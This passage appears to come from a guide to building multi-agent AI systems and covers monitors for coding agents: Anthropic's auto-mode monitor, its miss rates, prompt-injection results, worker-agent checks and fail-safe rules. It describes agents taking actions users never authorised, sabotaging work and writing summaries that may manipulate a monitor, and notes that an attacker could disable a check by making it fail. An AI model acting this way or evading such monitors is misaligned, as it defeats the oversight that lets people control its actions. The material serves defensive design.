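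A monitor should also judge what agents did from the raw log, since an agent's summary may be wrong or manipulative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for coding agents that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the monitor, and tool results because they may contain injected instructions. Including both made the monitor worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised.

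The monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test by the company in which the monitor blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands caught 14%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. With the monitor running, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the injection test provides little evidence about how much the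 monitor helps.

A worker agent receives the lead agent's instruction where a user's message would appear, so a harmful task can look as though the user authorised it. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks each task when the lead assigns it. When the worker finishes, the monitor reviews everything the worker did and warns the lead if it finds a problem.

A monitor with this narrow view can't notice the solar team's false date, because it never sees web pages. A developer could run two monitors. One would see only requests and actions and could block them, while the other would read pages and messages but could only ask for a review. If an injected instruction deceived the second monitor, that monitor still couldn't authorise an action.

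Running the monitor on a different model is a reasonable precaution, since text that deceives one model may not deceive another. But there is little evidence that it helps. COCO gained about as much from a monitor on the agents' own model as from one on a different model, and the fixer in McAllister and colleagues' test repaired sabotage by its own model. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the checker.

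For irreversible actions, the safest rule is one that no model can override. For example, the solar team's developer could make the original data read-only, so the coder couldn't delete it, whatever the monitor decided. Ordinary code could also hold every outgoing email until a person approves it. Such approvals should be rare, because people stop paying attention after many requests. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

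Finally, the developer has to decide what happens when the monitor crashes, runs out of time or returns an unreadable verdict. Treating every failure as a rejection can stop all work, as happened in the proof search. Treating failures as approvals would let an attacker disable the check by making the monitor fail. A better rule is for the system to let agents continue reading but hold any action that changes something, retry the check and alert a person. The system should handle an incomplete verdict the same way, since a message can look valid when part of it is missing.

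Designers also need to plan a response to repeated blocks. Anthropic's system hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, or ends the run if no user is present.
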